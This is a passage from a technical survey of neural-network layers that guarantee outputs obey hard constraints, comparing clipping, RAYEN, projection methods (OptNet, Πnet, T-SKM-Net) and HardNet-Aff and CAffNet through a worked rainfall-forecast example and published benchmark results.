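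In the rainfall example, fixing the total first leaves t at 2 and lowers c from 3 to 2, giving (2, 2). In the opposite order, c stays at 3 because that value breaks no rule on its own, and the method then has to raise t to 3. The result, (3, 3), has an error of 1.80, which is worse than the raw output's 1.5. Stoian and colleagues recommend an order that protects the outputs the network predicts best.

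The number of combined rules can grow exponentially when many rules share the same outputs. This did not happen in Min and Azizan's tests, which had up to 31 rules. If the rules change with the input, the method has to repeat the combining step each time, which Min and Azizan consider too computationally demanding to be practical.

Stoian and colleagues added the layer to five models that generate artificial data and tested each on six datasets. Between 3% and 100% of the generated rows broke a rule without the layer, and none did with it. In 29 of the 30 cases, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time taken to generate 1,000 rows. When they added the layer only after training, the rules still held, but the quality of the data barely changed, improving on 17 of 30 measures. Training with the layer in place improved 28 of the 30, so a network evidently benefits from training with the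 rules, beyond having its outputs corrected.

### Saturation

Layers that stop exactly at a limit have a weakness called saturation: past the limit, changing the raw output no longer changes the result. Suppose training could freely adjust the raw output (2, 3), where the truth is (2, 1.5). With the clipped fraction, any raw fraction above 1 gives the same forecast. Its gradient is zero, so training never lowers it. The forecast stays at c = t, and the squared error is

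(t − 2)² + (t − 1.5)²

This is lowest at t = 1.75, so training moves the total from the correct value of 2 to 1.75 and stops at (1.75, 1.75). The error there is 0.35, even though the true rainfall satisfies the rule and the layer could produce it.

C-DGM, with the total first in its variable ordering, and RAYEN, with its interior point at (2, 1), end at the same point for the same reason. Once RAYEN's step crosses the boundary, only its direction affects the output, so the gradient can move the forecast along the diagonal but cannot shorten the step to bring the forecast back inside.

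Real networks are less likely to get stuck like this, because all the examples share weights and the examples inside the limits still pass back gradients. But an output that is past its limit on every example gets no gradient to bring it back.

Sigmoid and softmax become nearly flat as their outputs approach the limits of their range. The slope of a sigmoid falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.045 at z = 3 and 0.000045 at z = 10, so learning almost stops when the output is close to 0 or 1. Frerix and colleagues saw slow training when they used softmax to weight corners, and attributed this to vanishing gradients. Rainfall forecasts pose a further problem because the correct value is often exactly zero. ReLU can output zero, but its slope is also zero for all negative inputs. Softplus avoids that flat region but never quite reaches zero.

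One remedy, which Tordesillas and colleagues suggest for RAYEN, is to penalize raw outputs that overshoot. The penalty pushes the network toward a shorter step during training, and the guarantee still holds because the layer is unchanged. Another is to compute gradients as if the layer weren't there, but when they tried this on a path-planning task, the loss was 2.47 times the best possible, compared with 1.01 times for ordinary RAYEN.

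The layer in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) finds the same point as RAYEN and then moves it part of the way back towards the interior point. The result gradually approaches the boundary as the raw output moves further out, but never reaches it. Different raw outputs always give different results, so the gradient never vanishes completely, although it still fades far outside the set. Schneider and Kuhn prove universal approximation for continuous targets that satisfy the constraints, a property that Min and Azizan list as unknown for RAYEN, C-DGM and the ray method.

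Schneider and Kuhn compared the layers on two tasks. The first was dividing money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. Their layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for projection. The second task was sending taxis to different parts of a city. Their layer and RAYEN both met 84% of demand, and projection met 72%. Avoiding the hard stop therefore helped only on the first task.

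The gradual stop also changes forecasts that were already permitted. With one typical setting of the formula, the layer turns (2, 3) into (2, 1.82), but also turns a correct forecast of (2, 1.5) into (2, 1.14). A network trained with the layer can learn to compensate by predicting larger steps, but adding the layer to a network that has already been trained would distort its correct forecasts.

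## Moving a forbidden prediction to the nearest allowed one

Orthogonal projection replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. It needs neither an interior point, as RAYEN does, nor an order in which to correct the outputs, as C-DGM does. If f is the raw output, the layer returns the z that solves

minimise ‖z − f‖² subject to z being in C(x)

where ‖z − f‖ is the straight-line distance between z and f. An output that already obeys every rule is its own nearest point, so the layer leaves it unchanged. A convex feasible set that includes its boundary has exactly one nearest point, whereas a non-convex set can have several.

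### One linear rule

A single linear rule has the form aᵀy ≤ b, where aᵀ is one row of the matrix A. If f breaks the rule, the nearest permitted point z lies on the boundary, where aᵀz = b. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, which is the direction of a, so z = f − s·a for some number s. Substituting this into aᵀz = b gives s = (aᵀf − b)/‖a‖². If f obeys the rule, s should be zero, and a maximum takes care of that:

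z = f − a · max(0, aᵀf − b) / ‖a‖²

In the rainfall example, the rule c ≤ t has a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. For the raw output (2, 3), aᵀf is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts half of (−1, 1) and returns (2.5, 2.5). The other rule, c ≥ 0, also holds there, so this is the nearest point that satisfies both rules. The error falls from 1.5 to 1.12.

That is worse than the error of 0.5 from RAYEN and the clipped fraction, which both stop at (2, 2), because projection splits the correction equally between the two outputs and the total was already right. If the truth had been (3, 3), with all the rain convective, the raw error would have been 1. Stopping at (2, 2) would have raised it to 1.41, while projection would have lowered it to 0.71. Projection isn't always the best correction, but under certain conditions it never makes the forecast worse.

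The formula also works when a and b depend on the input. Min and Azizan point out that control researchers had already used the formula to keep learned systems stable, but only for one inequality at a time.

### Why the squared error cannot grow

Let p be the projected forecast and y the truth.

1. Assume that the truth obeys the rules and that the feasible set is convex. The projected forecast p obeys the rules too, so every point on the straight line between p and y is permitted. These points have the form p + s(y − p), with s between 0 and 1.
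2. Because p is the nearest permitted point to f, no point on that line is nearer. Therefore ‖f − p − s(y − p)‖² ≥ ‖f − p‖².
3. Expanding the left side and cancelling gives s²‖y − p‖² − 2s(f − p)ᵀ(y − p) ≥ 0. Dividing by s and letting s shrink to zero leaves (f − p)ᵀ(y − p) ≤ 0. This step is pure algebra.
4. The raw squared error ‖f − y‖² equals ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − y‖² − 2(f − p)ᵀ(y − p). By step 3, the last term adds zero or more, so

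‖p − y‖² ≤ ‖f − y‖² − ‖f − p‖²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved. In the example it falls by 1, from 2.25 to 1.25, and the squared distance is 0.5.

Only Step 1 assumes that the allowed set is convex and that the true value satisfies the constraints, and it fails if either assumption doesn't hold. Step 2 requires p to be the nearest allowed point, so the proof doesn't cover RAYEN or clipping.

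The guarantee covers the squared error summed over all the outputs. A single output can get worse, as the total did when it moved from a correct 2 to 2.5. The sum of the absolute errors in the example stays at 1.5. The choice of units matters too. If a forecaster weights errors in the total more heavily than errors in the convective part, the projection has to use the same weights to measure distance, or the guarantee no longer applies to the forecaster's score.

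### Several rules at once

With several rules, applying the formula to each in turn may not be enough. Suppose the raw output (t, c) is (−1, −2), which breaks c ≥ 0 but obeys c ≤ t. Correcting c ≥ 0 gives (−1, 0), which breaks c ≤ t. Correcting that gives (−0.5, −0.5), which breaks c ≥ 0 again. Each further pair of corrections halves the distance to (0, 0), the nearest permitted point, but never reaches it. With other sets of rules, the corrections can also end at a permitted point that is not the nearest.

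Some layers accept this approximation. The layer in *T-SKM-Net*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), repeatedly draws a random sample of the rules and applies the formula to the most badly broken one. For inequality rules, they prove that the result's average distance from the raw output is at most twice that of the nearest permitted point. On random problems with 10,000 outputs, their layer took 23 seconds, while Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 104 seconds to find the nearest point.

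The proof above covers each of these corrections when the layer moves exactly onto the rule's boundary. A single linear rule defines a convex set, and a true value that obeys all the rules lies inside it. The squared error therefore cannot grow at any step, even if the final point isn't the nearest allowed one. In *Convex-SKM-Net*, Zhu, Zhang and Hou (2026) extend the idea to curved convex rules by replacing each curved boundary with a flat one that cuts off no allowed point. They prove that each correction moves the output closer to every allowed point.

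Finding the exact nearest point is harder because nobody knows in advance which rules will be tight there, meaning that they hold with equality. Fifty rules have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. A solver searches for a point z that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which use one multiplier λᵢ for each rule aᵢᵀz ≤ bᵢ:

- f − z = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ, so the correction is a weighted sum of the directions at right angles to the boundaries.
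- aᵢᵀz ≤ bᵢ, so z obeys every rule.
- λᵢ ≥ 0, so a rule can only push the output towards its permitted side.
- λᵢ(aᵢᵀz − bᵢ) = 0, so only a tight rule can push.

For this problem, any z that meets all four conditions is the nearest point. When the raw output is (2, 3), the multiplier is 0.5 for c ≤ t and zero for c ≥ 0. When it is (−1, −2), the multipliers are 1 for c ≤ t and 3 for c ≥ 0, so both constraints affect the nearest point even though the raw output violates only c ≥ 0.

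### Gradients through a solved problem

To train the network, we also need to know how the projected output changes when the raw output changes slightly. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) computes this by differentiating the KKT conditions at the solution. This avoids backpropagating through every step of the solver, which takes a lot of memory and computation. After a small change in f, tight rules stay tight and the multipliers of the other rules stay at zero. This gives linear equations for the change in z, regardless of how the solver found the solution.

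For the raw output (2, 3), the rule c ≤ t is tight, so the forecast can only move along the diagonal. Raising the raw c by 0.1 raises both forecasts by 0.05. At the corner (0, 0), both rules are tight, so the forecast cannot move and the gradient is zero. A raw output exactly on a boundary has no single derivative, because small steps inwards and outwards have different effects. Amos and Kolter prove that such points are negligibly rare.

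OptNet's layer can solve any strictly convex quadratic program, which minimizes a bowl-shaped quadratic function under linear constraints. Projection onto linear constraints is a simple case. The coefficients can depend on earlier layers, so the constraints can vary with the input. The network can also learn the constraints. In the main demonstration, OptNet learned most of the rules of 4×4 Sudoku from 9,000 solved puzzles.

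OptNet needs little extra computation to obtain its gradients because it reuses calculations from the solver. On a graphics processor (GPU), it solved 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for Gurobi on an ordinary processor. However, the computation grows with the cube of the problem's size, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at around 1,000 dimensions.

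In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to a much wider class of convex problems. The constraints can include, for example, a limit on wind speed, √(u² + v²) ≤ 40, where u and v are the eastward and northward components. The developer writes the problem in notation close to ordinary mathematics, and the paper's software, cvxpylayers, converts it to a standard form, solves it and computes the gradients. Where no derivative exists and the equations have no unique solution, the software uses a least-squares answer, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic.

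### How Πnet computes the projection

General solvers don't use the fact that the problem is a projection. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) designed a layer that does. It adds auxiliary variables so that it can split the feasible set into two simpler sets.

For the rainfall rules, the auxiliary number is w = t − c, so the rule c ≤ t becomes w ≥ 0. One of the simpler sets is the plane of all triples (t, c, w) with w = t − c, and the other is the box where c ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0. The permitted forecasts are the points in both sets. Projecting onto the plane takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box only requires clipping c and w at zero.

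Πnet finds the nearest such point with a method called Douglas–Rachford splitting. It keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

1. Find p, the nearest point to s on the plane.
2. Reflect s through p to get 2p − s. Replace its t and c with a weighted average of their values and the raw output, then clip the result to the box to get q.
3. Add ω(q − p) to s, where ω is a step size between 0 and 2.

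The averaging in the second step repeatedly pulls the result towards the raw output, so the method settles on the nearest permitted point rather than just any permitted one. Suppose the averaging uses equal weights, ω = 1, and s starts at (2, 3, −1). The first four forecasts, read from p, are (2, 3), (2.33, 2.67), (2.44, 2.56) and (2.48, 2.52). The violation falls by two-thirds each time, reaching 0.00005 mm by the tenth forecast.

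The layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, so its output can still slightly violate the inequality rules. It satisfies the equality rules up to rounding error, because p always lies on the plane. For linear rules, the violation shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, as in the example, but for curved rules it can shrink much more slowly. Running more rounds at inference reduces the violation without retraining.

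To compute gradients, Πnet uses the fact that s stops changing once the method has converged, so s = Φ(s, f), where Φ is one full round. Differentiating both sides gives linear equations for how s responds to f. Πnet solves these approximately with a second iterative method, which takes 25 steps by default, so it doesn't need to store the earlier rounds. Grontas and colleagues compared these gradients with ones obtained by slightly changing the raw output, and found that the difference shrank quickly with more steps.

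Πnet also rescales the equations before training. On a large test problem, automatic tuning set the number of rounds to 50 with rescaling and 350 without it.

### Accuracy and speed

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems, where the network must output the permitted point with the lowest value of an objective. The small problems had 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. All the constraints were linear, but half the tests used a non-convex objective. The table compares Πnet on a GPU with conventional solvers that solved the problems one by one.

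| Problem | One problem: solver | One problem: Πnet | 1,024 problems: solver | 1,024 problems: Πnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, convex objective | 0.6 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.62 s | 0.013 s |
| Large, convex objective | 60 ms | 6.3 ms | 62 s | 0.28 s |
| Small, non-convex objective | 33 ms | 5.6 ms | 42 s | 0.013 s |
| Large, non-convex objective | 10 s | 6.3 ms | 3 hours | 0.28 s |

A conventional solver is therefore the better choice for a single small convex problem, and it also gives a more accurate answer. Grontas and colleagues accepted an answer if its largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of problems. DC3, an earlier network that reduces violations by gradient steps, was faster than Πnet, but its violations on the large problems were too big for the answers to be useful.

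Πnet and cvxpylayers compute the same projection, so they can be compared more directly. On the small non-convex problems they reached nearly the same accuracy, but training took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers and 28 seconds with Πnet on a CPU, or 4 seconds on a GPU.

Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. Zhu and colleagues compared Πnet with Convex-SKM-Net at planning a small drone's flight under curved constraints. Πnet needed 400 rounds to bring every test output within a tolerance of 0.001, which took 76 to 304 milliseconds per plan, depending on the plan's length. The conventional solver MOSEK took 5 to 20 milliseconds, and Convex-SKM-Net took 1 to 3. The objectives of Πnet's plans were still within 0.6% of the best possible on average. Πnet's speed advantage depends on how many rounds a problem needs.

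Two newer layers build on projection for curved rules. *LMI-Net* (2026) applies the same splitting method to inequalities between matrices, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. *SOC-Net* (2026) handles limits on the length of a vector, such as the wind-speed limit above. Its output obeys the rule even if the calculation stops early, though the correction is then less accurate.

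### Adding the projection before or after training

A developer can train an ordinary network and add the projection only at inference. This works with any existing network and needs no gradients through the projection layer. By the proof, projection cannot increase the network's squared error, provided the true values satisfy the constraints. If the developer retrains the network with the layer in place, its raw predictions change, and the proof does not establish whether the new network is more accurate than the old one.

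Adding the layer after training also avoids saturation. The raw outputs (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) all project to (2.5, 2.5), so a gradient that passes through the layer is the same for all three. In the example, training through the layer would stop at (1.75, 1.75), as it did with the clipped fraction, but training without it would reach the truth at (2, 1.5). Schneider and Kuhn see the main weakness of projection as mapping many raw outputs to the same forecast.

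Training through the layer is useful because the network can learn to anticipate the correction. Grontas and colleagues give an example where the output must not exceed x. The objective is lowest at x + 2, which is forbidden, and the best permitted output is x − 2. A network trained without the constraint learns to output x + 2, and projection then moves this to x, which is permitted but worse than x − 2. In other problems the objective has no lowest value without the constraints, so a network trained without them diverges.

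These examples come from optimisation, where breaking a rule can improve the score. Breaking a rule brings no such gain for a forecaster trained on squared error if the true values obey the rules and the feasible set is convex, so projection only has to correct violations caused by imperfect fitting. The argument for training through the layer is therefore weaker for forecasts than for decisions.

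The measured difference between training through the projection and projecting only at inference ranges from tenfold to almost nothing. On the small non-convex problems, after about 8 seconds of training, Πnet's answers were on average 0.2% worse than the solver's when it trained through the projection and 2.2% worse when it projected only at inference. After 50 seconds, the first figure fell to 0.07%, while the second didn't improve.

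Zhu and colleagues found much smaller differences when they used T-SKM-Net both ways. On quadratic programs with a convex objective, the two versions' average objective values ranged from −10 to −14 and differed by at most 0.01. On a task of dividing money among shares, training through the layer raised the Sharpe ratio from 2.93 to 3.02. The shape of the objective may explain part of the contrast with Πnet, since a non-convex objective can lead an unconstrained network towards the wrong low point, as in the example with x − 2.

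Convex-SKM-Net provides another comparison, on power grids. For the largest grid with one type of curved constraint, training through the layer reduced the average gap to the best possible objective from 0.041% to 0.037%. But that version also learned how heavily to penalize corrections in different directions, and in a separate test this feature alone reduced the gap by 11%, enough to account for the whole improvement.

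The two approaches can also be combined. In joint training, Zhu and colleagues often turn T-SKM-Net on only for the last 10% to 20% of training. They also penalise violations in the raw output, much as Tordesillas and colleagues suggest for RAYEN.

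## Closed-form layers for several linear rules

When several rules interact, finding the nearest permitted point requires a solver or many rounds of correction. Min and Azizan's HardNet-Aff ("Aff" for affine) is a layer that avoids this by not requiring the corrected output to be the nearest permitted point. It uses a single formula to correct all the broken rules at once, even when the rules change with every input.

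### The HardNet-Aff formula

Suppose the rules are Ay ≤ b, where A and b may depend on the input, and the raw output is f. Call aᵢᵀy, the left-hand side of a rule, its value. The corrected output z has to meet two demands. If f breaks a rule, that rule's value at z must equal its limit. If f obeys a rule, the rule's value must stay as it was. One equation expresses both:

Az = Af − max(0, Af − b)

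The maximum is taken entry by entry. It is zero for a satisfied rule, so the value doesn't change. For a broken rule, it equals the violation, and subtracting it leaves exactly bᵢ.

Many different z may solve this equation. The one closest to f is

z = f − A⁺ max(0, Af − b), where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A gives back the previous equation, which proves that z obeys every rule. For a single rule, the formula reduces to nearest-point projection. If the rules also have lower limits, a second term of the same kind raises values that are too low. Setting a rule's lower and upper limits equal makes it an equality rule.

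In the rainfall example, the raw output (2, 3) satisfies −c ≤ 0, with a value of −3. The layer preserves that value, so c stays at 3. It must also bring the broken rule, c − t ≤ 0, to exactly zero, so it raises t to 3. The result, (3, 3), has an error of 1.80, compared with 1.5 for the raw output and 1.12 for the nearest permitted point, (2.5, 2.5). Min and Azizan call this parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundary of every satisfied rule. Here it moves horizontally, parallel to the line c = 0.

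The forecast satisfied c ≥ 0 by a wide margin, yet that rule determined the direction of the correction. Without it, the layer would have returned (2.5, 2.5). The proof that nearest-point projection cannot increase the squared error therefore doesn't apply to parallel projection. Parallel projection isn't always worse, though. It would have been exactly right if the truth had been (3, 3), with all the rain convective.

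*SOC-Net*, by Azizan, Min and two colleagues, explains that such a layer first minimises the change to the rule values, and only then the change to the outputs. Moving to (3, 3) changes the two rule values by 0 and 1, while moving to (2.5, 2.5) changes them by 0.5 and 1. By that measure (3, 3) is the smaller correction, even though it moves the forecast by 1 mm instead of 0.71 mm.

The two measures disagree most when the boundaries of two rules are nearly parallel. Suppose convective rain had to make up between 90% and 100% of the total, so the rules were c ≤ t and 0.9t − c ≤ 0. At (2, 3), the left side of the second rule is −1.2, so the rule holds, and the layer preserves that value. On the diagonal c = t, the left side is −0.1t, so t must be 12. The layer therefore changes a forecast of 2 mm of rain to 12 mm, although the nearby point (2.5, 2.5) obeys both rules.

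### When rules overlap

Besides the usual assumption that the feasible set is non-empty, the formula requires A to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs. Each row can have a lower and an upper limit, so n outputs can have up to 2n inequalities, but only in parallel pairs. A box fits this pattern, but the rainfall triangle that caps the total at 10 mm doesn't, because its sides run in three directions, which would require three rows for only two outputs.

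Adding a redundant rule can break the formula. For example, if a developer adds t ≥ 0 to the rainfall rules, written as −t ≤ 0, its row (−1, 0) is the sum of the other two rows, (0, −1) and (−1, 1), so AAᵀ has no inverse.

The trouble isn't only numerical, because for the raw output (2, 3) no forecast can meet all three of the layer's conditions. The layer would have to keep −c at −3 and −t at −2 while setting c − t to 0. But −t is always the sum of −c and c − t, which would be −3 here. Software that substitutes a more general pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, would return the compromise (2.33, 2.67), which still breaks c ≤ t by 0.33 mm.

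In this case the developer can delete the extra rule. The triangle needs all three of its rules, so none can be deleted. Recent applications still rely on the assumptions. For example, *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses HardNet-Aff and restates both.

### What the approximation theorem promises

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet-Aff preserves universal approximation. If plain networks can approximate every function of some kind arbitrarily closely, networks with the layer can do the same for every function of that kind that obeys the rules. The proof compares the raw output f and the corrected output z with a target y that obeys the rules. For rules with only upper limits, it runs as follows.

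1. Since Ay ≤ b, a raw output can exceed a limit by no more than its rule value differs from the target's. The list of violations is therefore no longer than A(f − y).
2. The correction is A⁺ times that list, so its length is at most ‖A⁺‖‖A‖‖f − y‖, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector.
3. Adding the raw error gives ‖z − y‖ ≤ (1 + ‖A⁺‖‖A‖)·‖f − y‖.
4. If A changes continuously with the input, and the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, the factor in brackets never exceeds some constant K. To get within ε of the target, it is enough to choose a plain network within ε/K of it.

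The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that a limited set of examples will identify them. The constant K can also be large. For its own layer, *SOC-Net* proves a tighter factor, the ratio between the most and the least that the rule matrix stretches a vector. The same argument works for linear rules, and the ratio is about 2.6 for the rainfall rules and about 38 for the version with the 90% limit.

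Parallel projection has an advantage in training on the running example. While c is above t and not negative, the layer returns (c, c), so the raw total has no effect. Starting from (2, 3), training lowers c. Once c falls to 2, the raw output is permitted and the layer leaves it unchanged, so training continues to the truth at (2, 1.5). The clipped fraction and nearest-point projection both stopped at (1.75, 1.75). HardNet-Aff would also stop there if it started from a raw output of (1, 3).

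In general, the gradient vanishes if the loss can fall only by moving the output directly away from the broken limits. It always vanishes if a network breaks as many rules as it has outputs. Min and Azizan reproduced the problem with a single training example, on which the network got stuck at the limit. The network escaped when they added a second example or made the training steps ten times larger. They also suggest a warm start, which means training without the layer for the first few passes through the data, optionally with a penalty on violations.

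### Rules in place of data

Min and Azizan first trained networks to fit an invented function of one number x between −2 and 2. The range had four stretches, each with its own ceiling or floor on the output y. A single input-dependent rule, a(x)·y ≤ b(x), covered all four, with a(x) equal to 1 for a ceiling and −1 for a floor. The 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2, so the networks had to extrapolate over 40% of the range. They then repeated the experiment with training data from the whole range. The table gives averages over five runs. DC3 is the earlier network that reduces violations by gradient steps.

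| Method | Data on part of the range: squared error | Largest violation | Data on the whole range: squared error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

When the training data covered only part of the range, HardNet-Aff's error was less than a tenth of the plain network's. The penalty, which acts only at the training points, didn't help.

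Outside the training data, the rules gave a lot of information about the true function. At x = 2, the true value is −2 and the ceiling is −1.5. At x = −2, the true value and the floor are both 5. A plain network that extrapolates to the wrong side of such a limit makes a large error, while HardNet-Aff moves the output back to the limit, which is close to the true value. The formulas for the function and its limits imply that a predictor that is perfect between −1.2 and 1.2 and copies the limits elsewhere would have a squared error of 0.16, the same as HardNet-Aff's.

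When the data covered the whole range, the gain in accuracy disappeared, and HardNet-Aff was slightly less accurate than the others. In a harder version, with both an upper and a lower limit on most stretches of the range and only ten training points across it, the plain network's error was 0.14 and HardNet-Aff's was 0.15. The other networks still broke the rules in both tests. A developer can therefore expect hard rules to improve accuracy where data are missing and the limits are tight. Elsewhere, the main benefit is the guarantee that predictions follow the rules.

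These tests involve one output and one row of A, so the layer is the same as nearest-point projection. The optimisation problems on which the plain network seemed to beat the solver by violating the rules are a better test of the multi-rule formula. They have 100 outputs and 100 rules, the most rules the layer can handle for that many outputs. HardNet-Aff satisfied every rule and reached an objective value of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for the conventional solver, −13.13 for a penalised network and −12.57 for DC3. It took 7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with 1,182 for the solver.

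### Steering a simulated robot

Min and Azizan also used the layer to choose actions for a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting two elliptical obstacles. To express obstacle avoidance as a rule about the next action, they used a control barrier function, which gives each state of the robot a safety margin h. The margin may shrink no faster than α·h, where α is a positive constant. The robot can therefore approach an obstacle quickly from far away, but the margin must stop shrinking as it reaches zero. Since the margin's rate of change depends linearly on the robot's two accelerations, each obstacle gives a linear rule whose coefficients and limit change with the robot's state.

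The cost in the table combines distance from the goal with control effort. The conventional filter takes an action from a simple controller that ignores the obstacles, then solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest safe action.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.62 | 0.2 ms |
| Penalty | 480 | 6.92 | 0.2 ms |
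| DC3 | 480 | 6.86 | 16 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet-Aff's cost was 8% higher than the penalised network's and 45% lower than the filter's. In the plotted example, the paths from the penalised network and DC3 also avoided the obstacles. A path can break the barrier rules without hitting anything, because the rules are stricter than a ban on collisions. The filter's cost is high because it stays close to the simple controller at each moment, whereas the networks were trained on the cost of entire paths.

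### CAffNet and its subsets of rules

Robots often have more rules than outputs. Speed limits, the edges of the workspace and several obstacles can easily add up to a dozen rules on two commands, which HardNet-Aff's rank condition excludes. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, remove the condition by considering subsets of the rules. If the raw output f breaks a rule, their layer calculates a candidate for each subset S:

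z_S = f − A_S⁺(A_S f − b_S) + (I − A_S⁺A_S)w

A_S and b_S contain only the rules in S, I is the identity matrix, and A_S⁺ is the general pseudoinverse. The first two terms give the point nearest to f where every rule in S is tight, if such a point exists. Tight rules define a face of the feasible set, such as a side or a corner. The last term moves the candidate along that face. A second network supplies the vector w, and the matrix in front of it removes any part of w that would move the candidate off the face. The layer then discards all candidates that break a rule and returns the remaining candidate closest to f.

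This example includes the redundant rule t ≥ 0 in the rainfall rules and sets w to zero. Tightening c ≥ 0 alone moves (2, 3) to (2, 0), tightening c ≤ t alone moves it to (2.5, 2.5), and tightening t ≥ 0 alone moves it to (0, 3), which violates c ≤ t. Tightening any two rules gives the corner (0, 0). The closest permitted candidate is (2.5, 2.5), so the redundant rule does not change the result.

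If any output satisfies the linear rules, so does at least one candidate, whatever w is. The set of permitted outputs has a smallest face, which is a corner or, if the set has no corners, a line or plane without edges. Every point on that face obeys all the rules, and the layer tries the subset of rules that defines the face, so one candidate always lies on it.

When w is zero, the layer returns the nearest permitted point, because it checks every combination of tight rules that a solver would have to check. CAffNet keeps universal approximation because w can be set to zero, and projecting an output to the nearest permitted point never moves it further from a permitted target.

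Training w can move the corrected output to a better point on the face. In the rainfall example, it could move the output from (2.5, 2.5) to (1.75, 1.75), the point on the diagonal closest to the truth, but not to the truth itself, because a corrected output always lies on a boundary.

One drawback is the number of subsets, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m rules. Subsets with more rules than there are outputs are unnecessary, so 13 rules on two outputs need only 91, but 50 rules on ten outputs would need more than ten billion. The output can also jump when two candidates are almost equally close to f, so nearly identical inputs may get noticeably different corrections.

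Zhao and colleagues compared CAffNet with HardNet-Aff and penalised networks on three tasks, each with more rules than HardNet-Aff's guarantee allows. They also added a penalty to HardNet-Aff to limit its violations.

The first task was an invented one-output function with two floors and two ceilings. CAffNet broke no rules and had a squared error of 0.0020, or 0.0012 when built on a transformer. HardNet-Aff's error was 0.0037 and the penalised network's was 0.0045. Results varied so much across the five runs that these differences are only weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another. The comparison also puts HardNet-Aff at a disadvantage, because keeping only the lower ceiling and the higher floor would leave a single row, and HardNet-Aff's guarantee would then apply.

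The second task was to solve small optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. CAffNet satisfied all the rules and reached an average objective of −0.343, compared with −0.349 for a conventional solver. The transformer version also satisfied them but reached only −0.158. HardNet-Aff violated nearly all the equalities, by up to 0.014, but it took 1.8 milliseconds for the 1,000 test problems, compared with 1.3 seconds for CAffNet and 26 seconds for the solver. CAffNet's time is unsurprising, since the rules, when written as inequalities, have 1,023 subsets of up to five.

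On the third task, a simulated wheeled robot had to get past three obstacles. HardNet-Aff and the penalised network each broke 2.6% of the rules and hit obstacles. CAffNet, trained with its layer in place, broke none and reached the area around the goal, at almost twice the cost. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network without the layer and added it afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal area.

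A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, tries only single rules and subsets of the largest useful size. On the optimisation problems, it reached the same objective value in about 45% less time. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this version and also lets a network learn how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. A simulated point robot then had an average cost of 226 with both the full and reduced versions, because they try the same subsets when there are two outputs. The best conventional filter had an average cost of 379, and none of the three broke a rule. For a simulated aircraft with three outputs, CAffNet-Lite was faster but had a higher cost after the same number of training passes.

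### A safe network computed in advance

Another way to avoid both the rank condition and the subsets is to do the difficult work before training. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, combine two networks. A task network learns to predict accurately and may break inequality rules. A safe network obeys every rule but needn't be accurate. The final output is a weighted average of the two:

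y = (1 − α)·(task output) + α·(safe output)

If the task output breaks no rule, α is zero. Otherwise α is the smallest weight on the safe output that brings the average into the feasible set. If the task output breaks a rule by v and the safe output satisfies it by a margin s, α must be at least v/(v + s). The layer calculates this fraction for every broken rule and uses the largest. Equality rules need a separate step before the averaging, in which a formula projects the task output onto them.

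In the rainfall example, suppose the safe output is (2, 1). The task output (2, 3) violates c ≤ t by 1, and the safe output satisfies it with 1 to spare, so α is 0.5 and the result is (2, 2). RAYEN gave the same result from the same starting point. The method is in effect RAYEN with an interior point that changes with the input.

The safe network is a linear function of the input, Fx, where F is a matrix. In optimisation under uncertainty, such a function is called a linear decision rule. Constante Flores and colleagues choose F to maximise the smallest margin by which any rule is met, across all allowed inputs. For example, suppose a generator must produce at least the demand x, which varies between 60 and 100, and at most 120. Always producing 110 is a best choice by this standard. It leaves a margin of at least 10 on both rules, though it wastes 50 units of power when demand is 60.

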